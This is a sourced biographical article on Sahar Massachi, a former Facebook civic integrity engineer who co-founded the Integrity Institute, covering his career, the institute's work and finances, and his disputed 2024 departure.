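# Sahar Massachi: Facebook civic integrity engineer and co-founder of the Integrity Institute

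## Education, early work and the years at Facebook

Sahar Massachi is an American software engineer who worked at Facebook from 2016 to 2019, for much of that time on teams that dealt with elections and civic life. In 2021 he and Jeff Allen, another former Facebook employee, founded the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit for people who protect users on online platforms. His career is of interest mainly because he has talked publicly about how engineers try to stop people from abusing a social network, and what happens inside the company when a fix conflicts with its other goals. Platform companies usually keep this work private.

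### What integrity work is

This is called *integrity work*, though "trust and safety" is the more common industry term for much the same field. In a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, transcribed in the center's *Governing the Social Media City* (2021), Massachi defined it as systematically solving the harms that users of a platform inflict on each other. He classed harm to users from outsiders as a matter of security and harm from the company itself as a matter of ethics. *How to save our social media by treating it like a city* (Massachi, 2021) lists hoaxes, hate speech, harassment and calls to violence as typical cases of integrity work.

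Content moderation deals with many of the same harms, but one post at a time, with a moderator deciding within seconds whether each post breaks the rules. If one account were posting in 400 groups every hour (the figure is Massachi's), moderators would have to read and judge the posts. An integrity worker would ask why any account can post in that many groups an hour and look for a way to make it harder, whatever the posts say. The approach comes from spam fighting and computer security, where the job is to find and close the loopholes attackers use. In *Applying Industry Integrity Experience to Tech Reform* (2023), an interview with George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy, and Politics, Massachi gave the more everyday example of a team arguing over how much weight to give retweets.

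Massachi prefers the word "integrity" to "trust and safety". It makes him think of structural integrity, and so of systems that people abuse, he said in the Berkman Klein Center's *All Tech Is Human Library Podcast Series #15* (2022). "Trust and safety" sounds to him like moderators and policy staff, and he was not sure that platforms had earned trust.

The boundary is not that clear. Massachi told the Harvard audience that trust and safety fits under the same heading, that he was still fighting to get people to use the term "integrity design", and that other integrity workers might disagree with parts of his account. In The Overhead Wire's *(Unedited) Podcast Transcript 369*, a February 2022 interview for a podcast about cities and transport, he also grants that some harms have little to do with spam-like behaviour. His example is child sexual abuse material, where the content itself is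 the problem and a limit on posting speed would not solve it.

### Brandeis and the first jobs

Massachi studied computer science at Brandeis University. The Org, a directory of professional profiles, lists a bachelor's degree in 2011 and a master's in 2012. Most of the public information about his student years comes from an admiring Brandeis alumni profile, *A Kinder, Gentler Web* (2022), which focuses more on his campus organising than his programming. He started a social justice blog called Innermost Parts. In 2009, when the university was short of money and planned to close its Rose Art Museum and cut back academic programmes, he organised student protests. The administration eventually gave students seats on the committees working out its response, and the museum survived. Massachi calls this his "foundational moment". A year later he helped organise a Celebrate Brandeis day in response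 to antisemitic and homophobic protests by the Westboro Baptist Church, and raised money for Keshet, a Jewish LGBTQ group.

Massachi wanted to work at MoveOn, the progressive campaigning organisation, and had not planned to work in technology. He took the master's degree "on a whim". He told The Overhead Wire that people would pay him very well to work on computers but very little to do good. Several of his early projects look like attempts to get around this problem.

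Massachi's first start-up, Innermost Labs, made apps for conferences with a $7,500 grant from Brandeis University, but it failed. Brandeis says he had two failed start-ups but names only that one. The other is presumably Finvisor, a financial services web app that, according to The Org, Massachi co-founded in 2014 and worked on as lead developer. He has also mentioned a failed attempt at an app for civic life, without naming it.

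His other jobs before Facebook were in data. The Berkman Klein Center's *Sahar Massachi*, a short official biography, mentions two without giving dates. He was the founding data scientist at Grovo Learning, an online training company, and he ran the data for fundraising at Wikipedia, where he was employed by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that operates the site. His work there concerned the banners that ask readers for donations.

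### From civic engagement to civic integrity

Massachi joined Facebook in early 2016. Friends thought the job went against his values and asked whether he was going there to change the company from within. He said no. He told The Overhead Wire that people who announce that plan before they start are probably lying to themselves, and that he wanted the money, the skills, the contacts and the line on his résumé. He also liked the product, which he used to keep track of friends in different cities. He first worked on a growth team, which tried to get people onto the platform and keep them there.

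Massachi then heard about the Civic Engagement team. In the Harvard talk he says he discovered it "pretty early on", but in the podcast he says it took about a year. The team helped Americans register to vote, gave people around the world information about elections, and helped them contact their elected officials between elections. It impressed Massachi because it had avoided a problem he knew from his own failed attempt. People who download an app about civic participation usually participate already, so the app misses the people it is for. Facebook could put the same features in an app those people already used.

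New members swore a "civic oath" to do what was right for people rather than for the company. Massachi remembered the team as something like a nonprofit inside a corporation, and a happy place to work.

After the 2016 US presidential election, it emerged that a Russian organisation, the Internet Research Agency, had used social media to interfere in the vote. Facebook set up an election integrity team, soon renamed Civic Integrity, and Massachi's work moved with it. Samidh Chakrabarti founded and led the team, according to Tech Policy Press' *Samidh Chakrabarti*. It first aimed to keep foreign and domestic actors from using Facebook to sway elections. Later it took on other kinds of abuse and extended its work to Instagram and WhatsApp.

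The new work was a large change for people who had been helping voters find their polling places, and Massachi called it "startlingly intellectually productive". He said that if any profession dominated the team, it was researchers with social science doctorates. Unlike outside critics, they had access to internal data and could run experiments on the live product. Over time, their attention shifted from particular incidents to the features of a social network that kept causing them.

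The public record gives few details about what Massachi himself built at Facebook. Brandeis University describes tools to encourage political involvement and tools to rein in efforts to manipulate opinion and undermine elections, but does not identify them. It adds that Mark Zuckerberg has discussed some of this technology and that some of it remains secret. Massachi told The Overhead Wire that he "helped build a lot of the first stuff" on Civic Integrity, but did not elaborate. The tools' names, how they worked and how well they worked are not public, so an outsider can judge his account of the setting he worked in but not his engineering.

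Massachi spent nearly four years at Facebook, only part of it on the civic integrity team. He started on the growth team, moved to Civic Engagement and then Civic Integrity, and finished with a few months on Presto, an open-source database engine unrelated to elections. If the podcast's dating is right, he spent about two and a half years on the two civic teams combined. The usual short version of his biography can suggest that he spent all four years on civic integrity. The Berkman Klein Center, for example, says he worked on that team "during a four year stint at Facebook".

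### Whether Facebook listened

Massachi told Brandeis University that the Civic Integrity team "did really heroic work," even if "not all the proposals we made were allowed to be implemented." He has complained in several places that a sound proposal could be blocked because it conflicted with another of the company's goals, such as getting people to use the product more.

Part of Massachi's explanation is how Facebook tested changes. It gave different versions of a feature to different groups of users and compared the numbers. In the Berkman Klein Center talk, Massachi said that the first numbers anybody saw after such a test measured growth, and none of them measured integrity. Every other team therefore had a reason to raise its own figures, and would often make the integrity team's problem worse without meaning to.

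Massachi also says Facebook did not apply its rules to powerful people. He told Brandeis University that Donald Trump "flagrantly violated Facebook rules for a long time" before the company "belatedly" chose to enforce them. He said people with power in society could break the rules to gain reach on Facebook, which then brought them more power. On the podcast, he described two ways exceptions are made. A large advertiser whose post has been removed can complain to its sales representative, who then argues inside the company for restoring it. Or a politician threatens to denounce the platform or ban it from a country, and the staff who must decide how to respond are also responsible for keeping politicians happy. He said this happens at "some" companies and did not attribute every detail to Facebook. He argued that even a few such exceptions do a lot of harm, because a small number of accounts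 cause most of the damage.

Massachi called Katie Harbath, Facebook's former public-policy director for global elections, "the face of the people who told us 'no'" in Fox Business' *Facebook’s former elections boss now questions social media’s impact on politics*, an article that first appeared in *The Wall Street Journal*. He also called her "the honorable opposition". By then she had resigned from Facebook and was working with the Integrity Institute. Harbath said that executives shaped policy partly by asking whether it would expose the company to attack, and that she spent 80 percent of her time on "escalations", meaning high-profile complaints and possible public-relations crises. She also praised Facebook's work on voter registration and on the transparency of political advertising.

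A much larger body of evidence came out in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a product manager who had joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on civic misinformation, leaked tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave some to the *Journal*, and 17 American news organisations reviewed the redacted copies that went to Congress, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. The *Journal* found that integrity staff felt the policy team often put business and political concerns ahead of risks to users. Lawfare's *What Is Integrity in Social Media?*, which introduces an interview with Massachi and Allen, describes a recurring pattern in the reporting on the documents, in which employees raise a concern and propose a solution, and executives reject it.

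In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in the main feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family. Company researchers later warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage, because angry posts drew the comments and reactions that the new ranking rewarded. In a memo answering the coverage, Facebook said the change was based on internal and external research. It also argued that American polarisation began decades before social media, and that polarisation had fallen in some countries where many people use it. That argument is a fair response to the idea that Facebook is the chief cause of polarisation, but it does little to answer the narrower complaint that staff saw a harmful side effect and could not get it fixed.

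Facebook replied that it had spent billions of dollars and hired tens of thousands of people to prevent such harms. The New Statesman reported that Zuckerberg rejected Haugen's charge that the company put profits before people, and asked why, if that were true, it would employ more people to deal with harmful content than any of its competitors. He also suggested that the leaked documents were cherry-picked.

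Massachi accepts much of this. He told the Harvard audience that, to his understanding, Facebook hired "a lot more integrity workers than anyone else" and deserved credit for it. But the size of a team is weak evidence of how often the company adopted its proposals, and the documents are better evidence. They mostly record refusals from the point of view of the people refused, though, and some of those proposals may have been bad. They also can't confirm Massachi's own experience in detail, because he doesn't say which of his proposals the company blocked.

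The team did not last long after the 2020 election. Alex Heath reported in The Information that Facebook was dispersing its roughly 300 members into a larger organisation called Central Integrity. Former employees said management had grown tired of the team's criticism, according to Nieman Lab. Facebook denied disbanding the team, VICE News reported in *Facebook whistleblower says company chooses profits over safety all the time*. Massachi had left about a year before the reorganisation.

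### Leaving Facebook, and 2020

Massachi has given two reasons for leaving Facebook. The first was frustration. He said in the Berkman Klein Center talk that as Civic Integrity became more important to the company, red tape grew and he had less room to "think big thoughts". He was angrier about executives who agreed to a set of rules, disliked the results, and then wanted different results. He said the job's ethical problems were seldom deep and were more of the form "Joel Kaplan is messing with the rules again". Kaplan ran the policy team and was Harbath's boss.

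The second reason Massachi left the team was that his partner was moving to the Boston area for a fellowship at Harvard, and Facebook told him he could not stay on Civic Integrity if he went too. This was the only reason he gave on the podcast.

The two accounts are fairly consistent if Massachi left the team and the company in separate steps. He lost his place on Civic Integrity because of the move, but he still had a job at Facebook, on Presto. He told Brandeis University that he wanted to prove he could do a pure engineering job, where being good at talking to people didn't count. He quit after a few months and a good review.

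He then listed himself on LinkedIn as "blissfully unemployed". The Org dates this period from 2020 to 2021, which can't be literally true, because he was an engineering lead at OpenLabs during the 2020 election. There he worked on the engineering behind polling and A/B tests, side-by-side comparisons like those Facebook ran on its features. Brandeis University says he tested how well outside groups' ads for Joe Biden worked, which seems to be the same job.

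He also began a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in August 2020, according to The Org's *Sahar Massachi*. At Facebook he had sometimes wished for outside help with problems that were partly technical and partly philosophical. At Harvard, people treated his views as new and interesting, which he took as a sign that they weren't hearing from people who had done his job.

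## Founding and leading the Integrity Institute, 2021 to 2024

In January 2021, while Massachi was a fellow at Harvard, he and Jeff Allen began talking about an independent organisation for integrity workers. Massachi called people he trusted and pitched them what he later called "a crazy idea", a think tank that would draw on the knowledge of people who had done the job. He wrote in *A big announcement*, his 2024 farewell letter, that about a dozen volunteers formed the first group. In July the founders held a retreat where prospective members worked out which problems the institute would address and what fixes it would propose. Brandeis University dates the institute's incorporation to September.

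The institute launched publicly in October, while newspapers were still reporting on the documents Frances Haugen had leaked. Allen and Massachi wrote in their launch statement, *A note from our Founders*, that the institute already had "dozens" of members and that they were paying for it themselves. The timing probably helped, because the leak had made people curious about what integrity teams did. The institute's press list, *In the Press*, includes a launch story in Protocol, podcasts from Lawfare and Tech Policy Press, and a New York Times Good Tech Award, all before the end of the year.

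Allen became chief research officer. He had been a physicist and astronomer before moving into data science in 2013, and had worked for political campaigns and for publishers trying to get more traffic from platforms. At Facebook, from 2016 to 2019, he studied what the company's systems rewarded publishers for doing. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites his 2019 finding that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy and repost material that had already drawn a lot of engagement.

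Massachi became executive director. He had worked for years on Facebook's civic teams, but his experience as an organiser mattered at least as much, because the group began with phone calls and volunteers. Fundraising was also part of his job. He told Brandeis University that he went to New York in November 2021 to ask an unnamed internet "titan" for money, and that the titan told him to apply to their foundation. Massachi wanted to give "people who are busy bailing out the boat" somewhere to think about the theory behind their work.

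### How the institute works

The Integrity Institute is partly a professional association and partly a think tank. Its *Membership* page describes it as a "neighborhood cafe for integrity professionals, with a workshop attached". Members are welcome to join just for the community, without taking part in the workshop.

Applicants usually need at least six months' experience of integrity work at a platform. The platform can be a dating app, a game or an online marketplace as well as a social network. People who have only consulted for platforms don't qualify. Membership is free and continues if a member changes jobs or leaves the field. Members join as individuals and don't represent their employers, so people still working at a platform can take part.

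Every member agrees to an oath, which Massachi has called a "Hippocratic oath" and which recalls the civic oath his old team swore at Facebook. The founders argued that integrity workers, like doctors and lawyers, have duties to people other than their immediate clients. Members also accept a confidentiality policy, and the founders promised to work without breaking anyone's non-disclosure agreement. The promise protects members who still work in the industry, but it also prevents outsiders from checking some of what the institute's members know. For example, when Cunningham and colleagues report a company's private results, they often identify the company only as "one platform".

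All the members were volunteers at first. The institute later hired staff, and by spring 2024 its *Meet Our Founders* page listed eight besides Allen and Massachi. Members could also apply to be visiting fellows, who worked part-time for six months on their own project, with a staff sponsor and their expenses paid. Allen and Massachi told Rachel Fagen, the institute's first director of operations, that "much of what we became traces back to you" in *Farewell to Rachel Fagen, Founding Director of Operations*.

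People who had been involved in Facebook's civic work held many of the institute's top positions. The two outside board members in spring 2024 were Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led Civic Integrity, and Paul Gowder, a law professor who had advised that team as a visiting academic. Katie Harbath, Massachi's old opponent on Facebook's policy side, chaired the community advisory board in 2022 and led the elections programme.

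### Explaining without lobbying

Massachi was proud that the institute had kept to one identity: "we're not advocates; we are scientists." It would explain how platforms work to lawmakers, journalists, academics and companies. When Brandeis University asked whether the US government should regulate social media more strongly, he declined to say, though he didn't rule it out.

The argument for this was mostly about credibility. In a pitch deck for donors, the Integrity Institute (2022) said that people with inside experience could rebut bad-faith arguments. A critic might attack a company for something that isn't really a fault, or an opponent of regulation might insist that a proposed rule can't be implemented. An engineer who has built a platform's systems can answer both, and will be easier to believe if neither side sees them as a campaigner. The institute also committed to taking no grants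 from platforms.

In practice, "scientists" and "advocates" are hard to separate. In the same deck, the institute said it did "advocate for companies to change their organizational design" to give integrity staff more power, and it listed legislation among its routes to impact. The trade publication MediaPost called it an advocacy group in *TikTok And Twitter Amplify Most Misinformation, Report Finds*. Massachi said the institute was partisan only for its members, its oath and "our shared diagnosis of how to fix the internet", but the last of these is a position on a disputed question. The institute took sides on how companies should design platforms, though it could still claim to be giving advice rather than running a campaign.

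### Members and money

The institute had 78 members in August 2022 and more than 200 by April 2023. In February 2024 it reported 400 members, with experience at over 40 platforms. It kept growing after Massachi left, and now reports more than 600 members on its *Research* page.

Part of this growth came from layoffs at technology companies, which cut hundreds of trust and safety workers, and perhaps thousands, starting in late 2022. Introducing the Integrity Institute's annual report for 2023, Allen wrote that people who lost these jobs also lost their colleagues, and that "surprise reunions" were common when new members joined. Membership costs nothing and doesn't lapse when someone changes jobs, so the count can rise even if many members do very little.

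Massachi won a $50,000 Roddenberry Fellowship in October 2021 and used the money to help fund the institute. By the summer of 2022, the institute had raised over $1 million. It said its donors included the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the campaign group Avaaz, and Debra Fine and Martin Schneider. Knight gave $520,000 for work on elections, though that may be part of the $1 million.

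The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's grants are easier to determine because it publishes its own records. Its *Integrity Institute* entry lists $1 million for general operations, awarded in May 2023 for twelve months. The foundation added $50,000 that October for planning "after spinoff". The known grants total a little over $2 million, or about $2.6 million if the Knight elections money was separate. In the 2022 deck, the institute had said it needed another $1 million that year, $2.8 million in 2023 and $3.6 million in 2024.

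The word "spinoff" is puzzling because the founders had incorporated the institute in 2021. Allen likewise calls 2023 its "first year as an independent nonprofit" in the introduction to the annual report. Most likely, another charity had handled the institute's money and administration until then, a common arrangement for new nonprofits in the United States.

### The misinformation dashboard

In October 2022, before the US midterm elections, the institute launched a dashboard that tracked how well false posts did on five platforms. Allen wrote the analysis, and Harbath led the programme it belonged to. The Berkman Klein Center lists the New York Times's coverage as a story about Massachi's work with the dashboard, but he didn't write the published report.

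Allen started from a pattern that Mark Zuckerberg had described in 2018: the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it. If a platform then promotes whatever it expects people to engage with, false posts should spread further than an account's ordinary ones. Allen, in *Misinformation Amplification Analysis and Tracking Dashboard*, measured this with a ratio, the misinformation amplification factor:

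engagement on the false post ÷ average engagement on the same account's earlier posts

Organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network had identified the false posts. Allen calculated each account's average from all its posts in the previous two weeks, or from its previous 15 posts if there were too few. If an account's posts usually get 200 reactions, comments and shares, and a false one gets 2,000, the factor is 2,000 ÷ 200, or 10. Allen found a factor of about 10 for two sample posts on TikTok and Instagram.

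To get a figure for a whole platform, he averaged the logarithms of the factors, so that a few enormous hits wouldn't swamp the rest. Two posts with factors of 2 and 50 have an ordinary average of 26, but by this method they average 10. These were the results at launch:

| Platform | Average factor | 90% confidence interval | What counted as engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 35 | 25–51 | Favourites, replies, retweets |
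| TikTok | 29 | 9.5–91 | Views |
| YouTube | 6.1 | 3.3–12 | Views |
| Facebook | 4.2 | 3.5–5.0 | Reactions, comments, shares |
| Instagram | 2.9 | 2.4–3.5 | Likes, comments |

Allen attributed the differences to the platforms' design. A retweet took a tap and a confirmation, while sharing on Facebook took more steps. TikTok recommended public videos from accounts that users didn't follow, and Instagram had few ways to reshare a post into other people's feeds. Video on Facebook had a factor of 14, well above the platform's average, and depended heavily on recommendations.

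The gap between Twitter and Facebook is the most convincing result. Fact-checkers might have been checking different sorts of claims on the two sites, so Allen repeated the comparison using only claims they had found on both, and the gap hardly changed. The TikTok figure is much less certain, and its interval overlaps even with YouTube's. Comparing views on one site with likes and comments on another is also risky, because they may not rise together.

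A bigger problem is that the sample came from fact-checkers, who are more likely to notice a post that has already spread. Such posts will usually beat their account's average whether they are true or false. Allen acknowledged the bias and said he had checked that the findings held for copies of a claim that fact-checkers had searched for later. He still concluded that all the large platforms were creating "a clear incentive structure to lie". To show that, he also needed the ratio for accurate posts that fact-checkers had noticed in the same way, which he didn't report.

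The institute's later *2022 US Midterm Elections Misinformation Amplification Analysis* found that falsehoods about elections and voting had a significantly lower amplification factor on Twitter than misinformation in general. It found no significant difference on Facebook and Instagram. A follow-up on Nigeria's 2023 election again found much more amplification on Twitter than on Facebook.

### The elections guide

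More than 30 members contributed to the institute's briefings on elections. The institute published the first, *Elections integrity best practices* (2023), as a slide deck in May of that year, mainly for newer and smaller platforms. These platforms often have nobody who has worked on an election before. The contributors expected 65 elections in 54 countries in 2024.

They advise a company to begin by listing the ways people could use its product for politics and the countries with upcoming elections where it has users. It should then give each country a risk score based on factors such as the date of the vote, the amount of political activity on the platform and the danger of violence. A start-up can make one employee responsible for elections alongside other work. The contributors argue that a platform big enough to affect a country's election result can afford to pay people to work on the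 problem.

The next step is an audit of existing protections, such as account security for candidates and rules against false voting information. The company can add temporary measures for the election period, such as linking to official voting information, slowing the spread of posts or making new accounts wait before they can reach many people. The contributors warn that slowing posts will hurt the company's activity and growth figures, which is the conflict Massachi complained of at Facebook.

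Much of the advice is about making decisions quickly. A platform should be able to rule on a new post by a presidential candidate within an hour, and should record who decided and why. Staff should rehearse crises, such as the hacking of a candidate's account or a fake announcement of the result, with some people from outside the product team. They should also get to know local civil society groups, ideally a year before the vote, because those groups will be too busy later.

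The contributors acknowledge the weaknesses of several measures. Users stop noticing warning labels, and fact-checks often appear after most of a post's audience has seen it. A ban on political advertising also blocks campaigns that encourage people to vote, and requires someone to decide what counts as political. The contributors also caution against judging a programme by how many posts it removes, since that measures the company's actions rather than their effects. However, the guide records practitioners' judgement and contains very little data on how well the recommended measures performed.

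### Influence in Brussels and at Pinterest

Massachi wrote in his farewell that members had "helped shape multiple pieces of EU policy". Outside evidence supports a narrower claim. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) explains how services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can reduce risks to elections, as the Digital Services Act requires. It says companies should draw on existing best practices, and it cites the institute's elections programme as one of several examples.

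So the Commission knew the work and thought it worth recommending, but didn't credit the institute with any particular measure. The Commission's document and the institute's guide both recommend dedicated election teams, links to official information and a review after the vote. But the guide says platforms often provided official voting information already, so the overlap can't show that one document influenced the other.

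The only evidence of the institute's work on the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments by platforms and others, comes from the institute itself. It says on its home page that members marked up draft chapters and met the Commission and European media regulators. In the 2022 deck it says that it advised the code's signatories on what figures to demand from platforms. In its funding announcement it made the stronger claim that it had "directly impacted" the code. In August 2023 Massachi told IDDP that he planned to study whether the reports platforms filed under the code were useful.

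Companies seem to have been a harder audience than policymakers. Massachi's farewell describes briefings for officials in every branch of government but names only one company, Pinterest. He wrote that companies like Pinterest were changing how they design their products as well as their policies, "thanks in part to us". The paper by Cunningham and colleagues had ten authors, including two Pinterest employees, and came out of a daylong workshop with people from seven platforms. Tom Cunningham and Allen represented the institute. Pinterest then produced a field guide on the same subject with the institute and the University of California, Berkeley, as Search Engine Land reported in *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*.

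The subject was how to rank posts by something other than predicted clicks and likes, such as user surveys or quality ratings. The paper gives companies a commercial reason to try this. When Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a test group, those users were more active after a month, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, but less active than other users after two years. YouTube's watch time was down 0.5 percent three weeks after it demoted "trashy" videos, but had more than recovered by three months.

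Pinterest's engineers have since cited the workshop paper, along with earlier research, in an article about using surveys to train their recommendation system. A repost of the article attributes the work to Pinterest. The citation is good evidence that the engineers read the paper and found it useful, but it doesn't establish that the institute changed their design. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they were already using surveys of this kind.

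## The 2024 departure and what followed

Massachi left the Integrity Institute in spring 2024, almost certainly in May. His farewell letter is undated, but the institute's tax filing for that year, as republished on the website Siviq, lists him as board president until May 2024 and Samidh Chakrabarti as president from then on. *Get To Know Our New Interim ED and New Board Members*, which the institute published later that year, also puts Chakrabarti's election as chair in May. These dates apply to Massachi's seat on the board, but he seems to have given up the executive directorship at the same time, since he wrote in the farewell that he would now take part "as a member".

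The institute paid Massachi $68,385 in 2024 and Allen $103,184. The two had earned almost the same in 2023, so Massachi received roughly eight months' pay for what looks like five months' work. The filing contains no explanation for the difference, but severance, unused holiday or a few months of handover work could account for it.

### Why he left

In his farewell, Massachi wrote that he had achieved "the goal every founder should have", an organisation that could thrive without him. He was tired after three years of "nonstop work" and wanted to rest. But his priority was now defending American democracy in an election year, and he wrote that the kind of help he had in mind wouldn't fit the institute's way of working or its public stance.

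That reason is plausible because the institute is a 501(c)(3) charity, which US law forbids from supporting or opposing political candidates. If his 2020 work at OpenLabs included testing ads for Joe Biden, he couldn't have done anything like it in the institute's name. Such work would also have undermined his own rule that the institute's people were scientists and not advocates.

Allen sent a second message, *Important news from Integrity Institute*, the same day on behalf of the board. It thanked Massachi for his work in founding the institute and wished him well, but gave no reason for his departure.

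WIRED later gave a different account, reporting that an outside human-resources firm had investigated staff complaints and that Allen and the two independent directors had agreed that Massachi should leave. Most of WIRED's sources were anonymous. Massachi said that he had resigned voluntarily, and he did not comment on the investigation.

Neither the two messages nor the institute's later announcements about its leadership mention an investigation or give any findings. The complaints therefore remain allegations, and outsiders cannot tell from the institute's statements whether the firm upheld them.

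The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Massachi could have resigned voluntarily while knowing that his colleagues wanted him to go, and he could also have sincerely wanted to work on an election. In spring 2024 the board consisted of the two founders plus Chakrabarti and Paul Gowder. If WIRED's report is right, the other three members all thought Massachi should leave, which would have made it very hard for him to stay even if he had wanted to.

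The friendly tone of the two messages is weak evidence either way, because organisations rarely air a dispute when they announce a departure. The transition plan is a little more informative. Allen named a leadership team of three: himself as chief research officer, Rachel Townsend as managing director and David Jay as interim community director. The board would work out a long-term arrangement "in the coming weeks", so the institute had people ready to run it day to day but hadn't chosen a successor. That suggests a fairly quick departure, though a small nonprofit might not have chosen a successor in advance anyway.

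### Disputes inside the institute

WIRED also described disagreements about how the institute was run, including over a document called "How We Work", the founders' competing priorities, a board that was slow to admit outsiders, and discussion of the Gaza war on the institute's Slack. Allen, not Massachi, ordered the deletion of posts in April.

The tax filings at least partly support the point about the board. Siviq's copy of the 2023 return lists three voting members: Massachi as chair, Allen, and Gowder, the only one the institute counted as independent. Both founders drew salaries from the organisation, and together they could outvote Gowder. This changed when Chakrabarti joined. On a board of four, neither founder could win a vote against the other without an outsider's support.

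The board may have been small because the institute had been independent for only about fourteen months when Massachi left. Until 1 March 2023 it was a project of Community Partners, a California charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor, according to the Integrity Institute's *About Us*. Under that kind of arrangement, the sponsor is legally responsible for the project's money, so the project has less need of a full board. Still, by the time Massachi left, the institute was a charity spending more than a million dollars a year, and one independent director was not much oversight.

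Rachel Fagen, the former director of operations, made her criticism under her own name, unlike most of WIRED's sources. She had joined as the first employee in January 2022, when the institute had 45 members and $115,000, and expected the job to be "a six-month gig". She left nearly two years later, a few months before Massachi.

Her farewell message, as Fagen and colleagues published it, was warm. She called leaving "such a tough decision" and thanked Allen, Massachi and others for "thoughtful conversations leading up to this moment". She was writing on the institute's internal Slack to people she planned to stay in touch with, so the warmth is little reason to doubt what she said later.

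### The institute without Massachi

Later in 2024 the institute brought in Karin Sabey, who had managed healthcare institutions and served as interim head of several nonprofits, as interim executive director. The Integrity Institute said it was moving from "a scrappy startup to a more mature organization", and that Sabey would put it in good working order while it looked for a permanent leader. It listed operations, fundraising and compliance among the things it needed to get right. These are common concerns for young nonprofits, and are likely to be the weakest areas of a group built by volunteers.

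Three new directors joined the board: Megan Stifel, chief strategy officer at the Institute for Security and Technology; Wafa Ben-Hassine, who worked on responsible technology at the Omidyar Network, one of the Integrity Institute's donors; and Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project. Unlike Massachi and Chakrabarti, none of the three came from Facebook's civic teams. Gowder stepped down after a three-year term.

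The two filings show how much the institute's governance and finances changed:

| | March–December 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.03 million | $1.04 million |
| Spending | $1.08 million | $1.63 million |
| Surplus or deficit | $1.95 million surplus | $0.59 million deficit |
| Net assets at year end | $1.95 million | $1.35 million |
| Voting board members | 3 | 6 |
| Independent members among them | 1 | 5 |

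The institute's revenue fell by two-thirds in the year Massachi, one of its main fundraisers, left. His departure is probably not the only reason. American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor promises it, so revenue can drop sharply the following year. The 2023 figure may also include money that the institute brought over from Community Partners.

The rise in spending is also smaller than it looks because the first filing covers only ten months. Total spending rose by about half, but average monthly spending rose by about a quarter. At the end of 2024, the institute's net assets would have covered about ten months of spending at that year's rate, but donors had restricted how more than half of the money could be used.

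The search for a permanent leader ended with Alba Cruz-Hacker, who introduced herself as chief executive in the Integrity Institute's *A Message From Our New CEO* (2025), dated 4 November, almost eighteen months after Massachi left. Her official biography describes more than two decades of running organisations in the nonprofit, corporate and government sectors, but doesn't mention a job on a platform's integrity team. Allen continued to lead the institute's research.

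Cruz-Hacker also described the members differently from Massachi. In his farewell, he had been proud that they were not advocates, whereas she praised them for choosing to "speak up and urge individuals, organizations, and governments to do better for humanity". Her welcome message alone doesn't amount to a change of policy.

By June 2026, Stifel was the only director left from 2024. The others were Bhupesh Madan, who had spent his career in finance; Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy at Meta, Facebook's parent company; and Theodora Skeadas, a policy specialist who had worked at Twitter. Neither founder was on the board. The Integrity Institute's listed team had shrunk from ten people in spring 2024, including both founders, to five, including Allen and Cruz-Hacker. It still had its research programme, its fellows and a growing membership, so Massachi was right that it could continue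 without him. It is harder to say whether it was thriving, given the smaller staff and the deficit in 2024.

### Massachi since 2024

In his farewell, Massachi said that besides the election work, he planned to catch up on his writing, see more of his friends and neighbours in person, and look into technology he had missed, especially AI. He said he would remain a member of the institute and keep using its Slack. He directed readers to his website, sahar.io, and to a "nascent" Substack newsletter labelled "growth and what comes next".

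It isn't clear how much of this he went on to do. His letter didn't name a campaign or an employer, and it described the election work only as "meaningfully participating" in the 2024 cycle, which could mean anything from volunteering to a senior technical job. The dated public record of his career, as far as it can be traced, ends with his departure and his comments to WIRED about it, and doesn't show what he worked on in 2025 or 2026.

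Several online profiles still describe him as the institute's executive director, so they are a poor guide to this period. One is on the Berkman Klein Center's website, where the center marks the page as belonging to a former member of its community and possibly out of date. The latest dated item on the page is from 28 March 2024, a discussion of democracy and social media in a year of many elections. The page also describes him as a former fellow who is "now" an affiliate, which may also be outdated.

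A Skoll Foundation biography lists him with the same job title and repeats much of the center's wording. Both profiles probably come from one text that Massachi or the institute supplied before he left, so the Skoll biography adds no evidence that he kept the job or returned to it. Both list him on the advisory committee of the Louis D. Brandeis Legacy Fund for Social Justice, without dates.

The institute's 2026 staff and board page doesn't list him, which confirms that he no longer has a formal post there. He may well still be a member, because the page doesn't name ordinary members.

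## His views on platform design, company power and AI

Massachi set out his case for integrity design in a December 2021 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, expanding on a talk he gave at Harvard that April. He compares social media to a marvellous new city where raw sewage runs in the streets, and asks why people in physical cities can hold conferences without mass harassment and start clubs that don't become propaganda machines.

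His answer is that physics limits what a propagandist can do in a physical city. The propagandist has one voice and a limited amount of money, and taking on a new identity requires forged documents and a lot of hard work. Societies have developed rules and norms that more or less control bad behaviour under those conditions. Online, one person can run a large number of fake accounts, post in many places at once and pose as someone on another continent, all for almost nothing. The old rules were made for conditions in which nobody could do this.

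Platforms have mostly responded by punishing people afterwards. Massachi compares content moderators to police, judges and juries combined, and thinks they can't keep up. There will never be enough of them, and if the worst behaviour gets the most attention, anyone who loses an account has a strong incentive to spend two minutes opening another. Traffic police couldn't make roads safe without lane markings, speed limits or lights either, so he concludes that platforms should use design to restore some of the limits of the physical world. He would keep some moderators, but have them work more like Sherlock Holmes, finding out whether an account belongs to a ring and which loophole it used.

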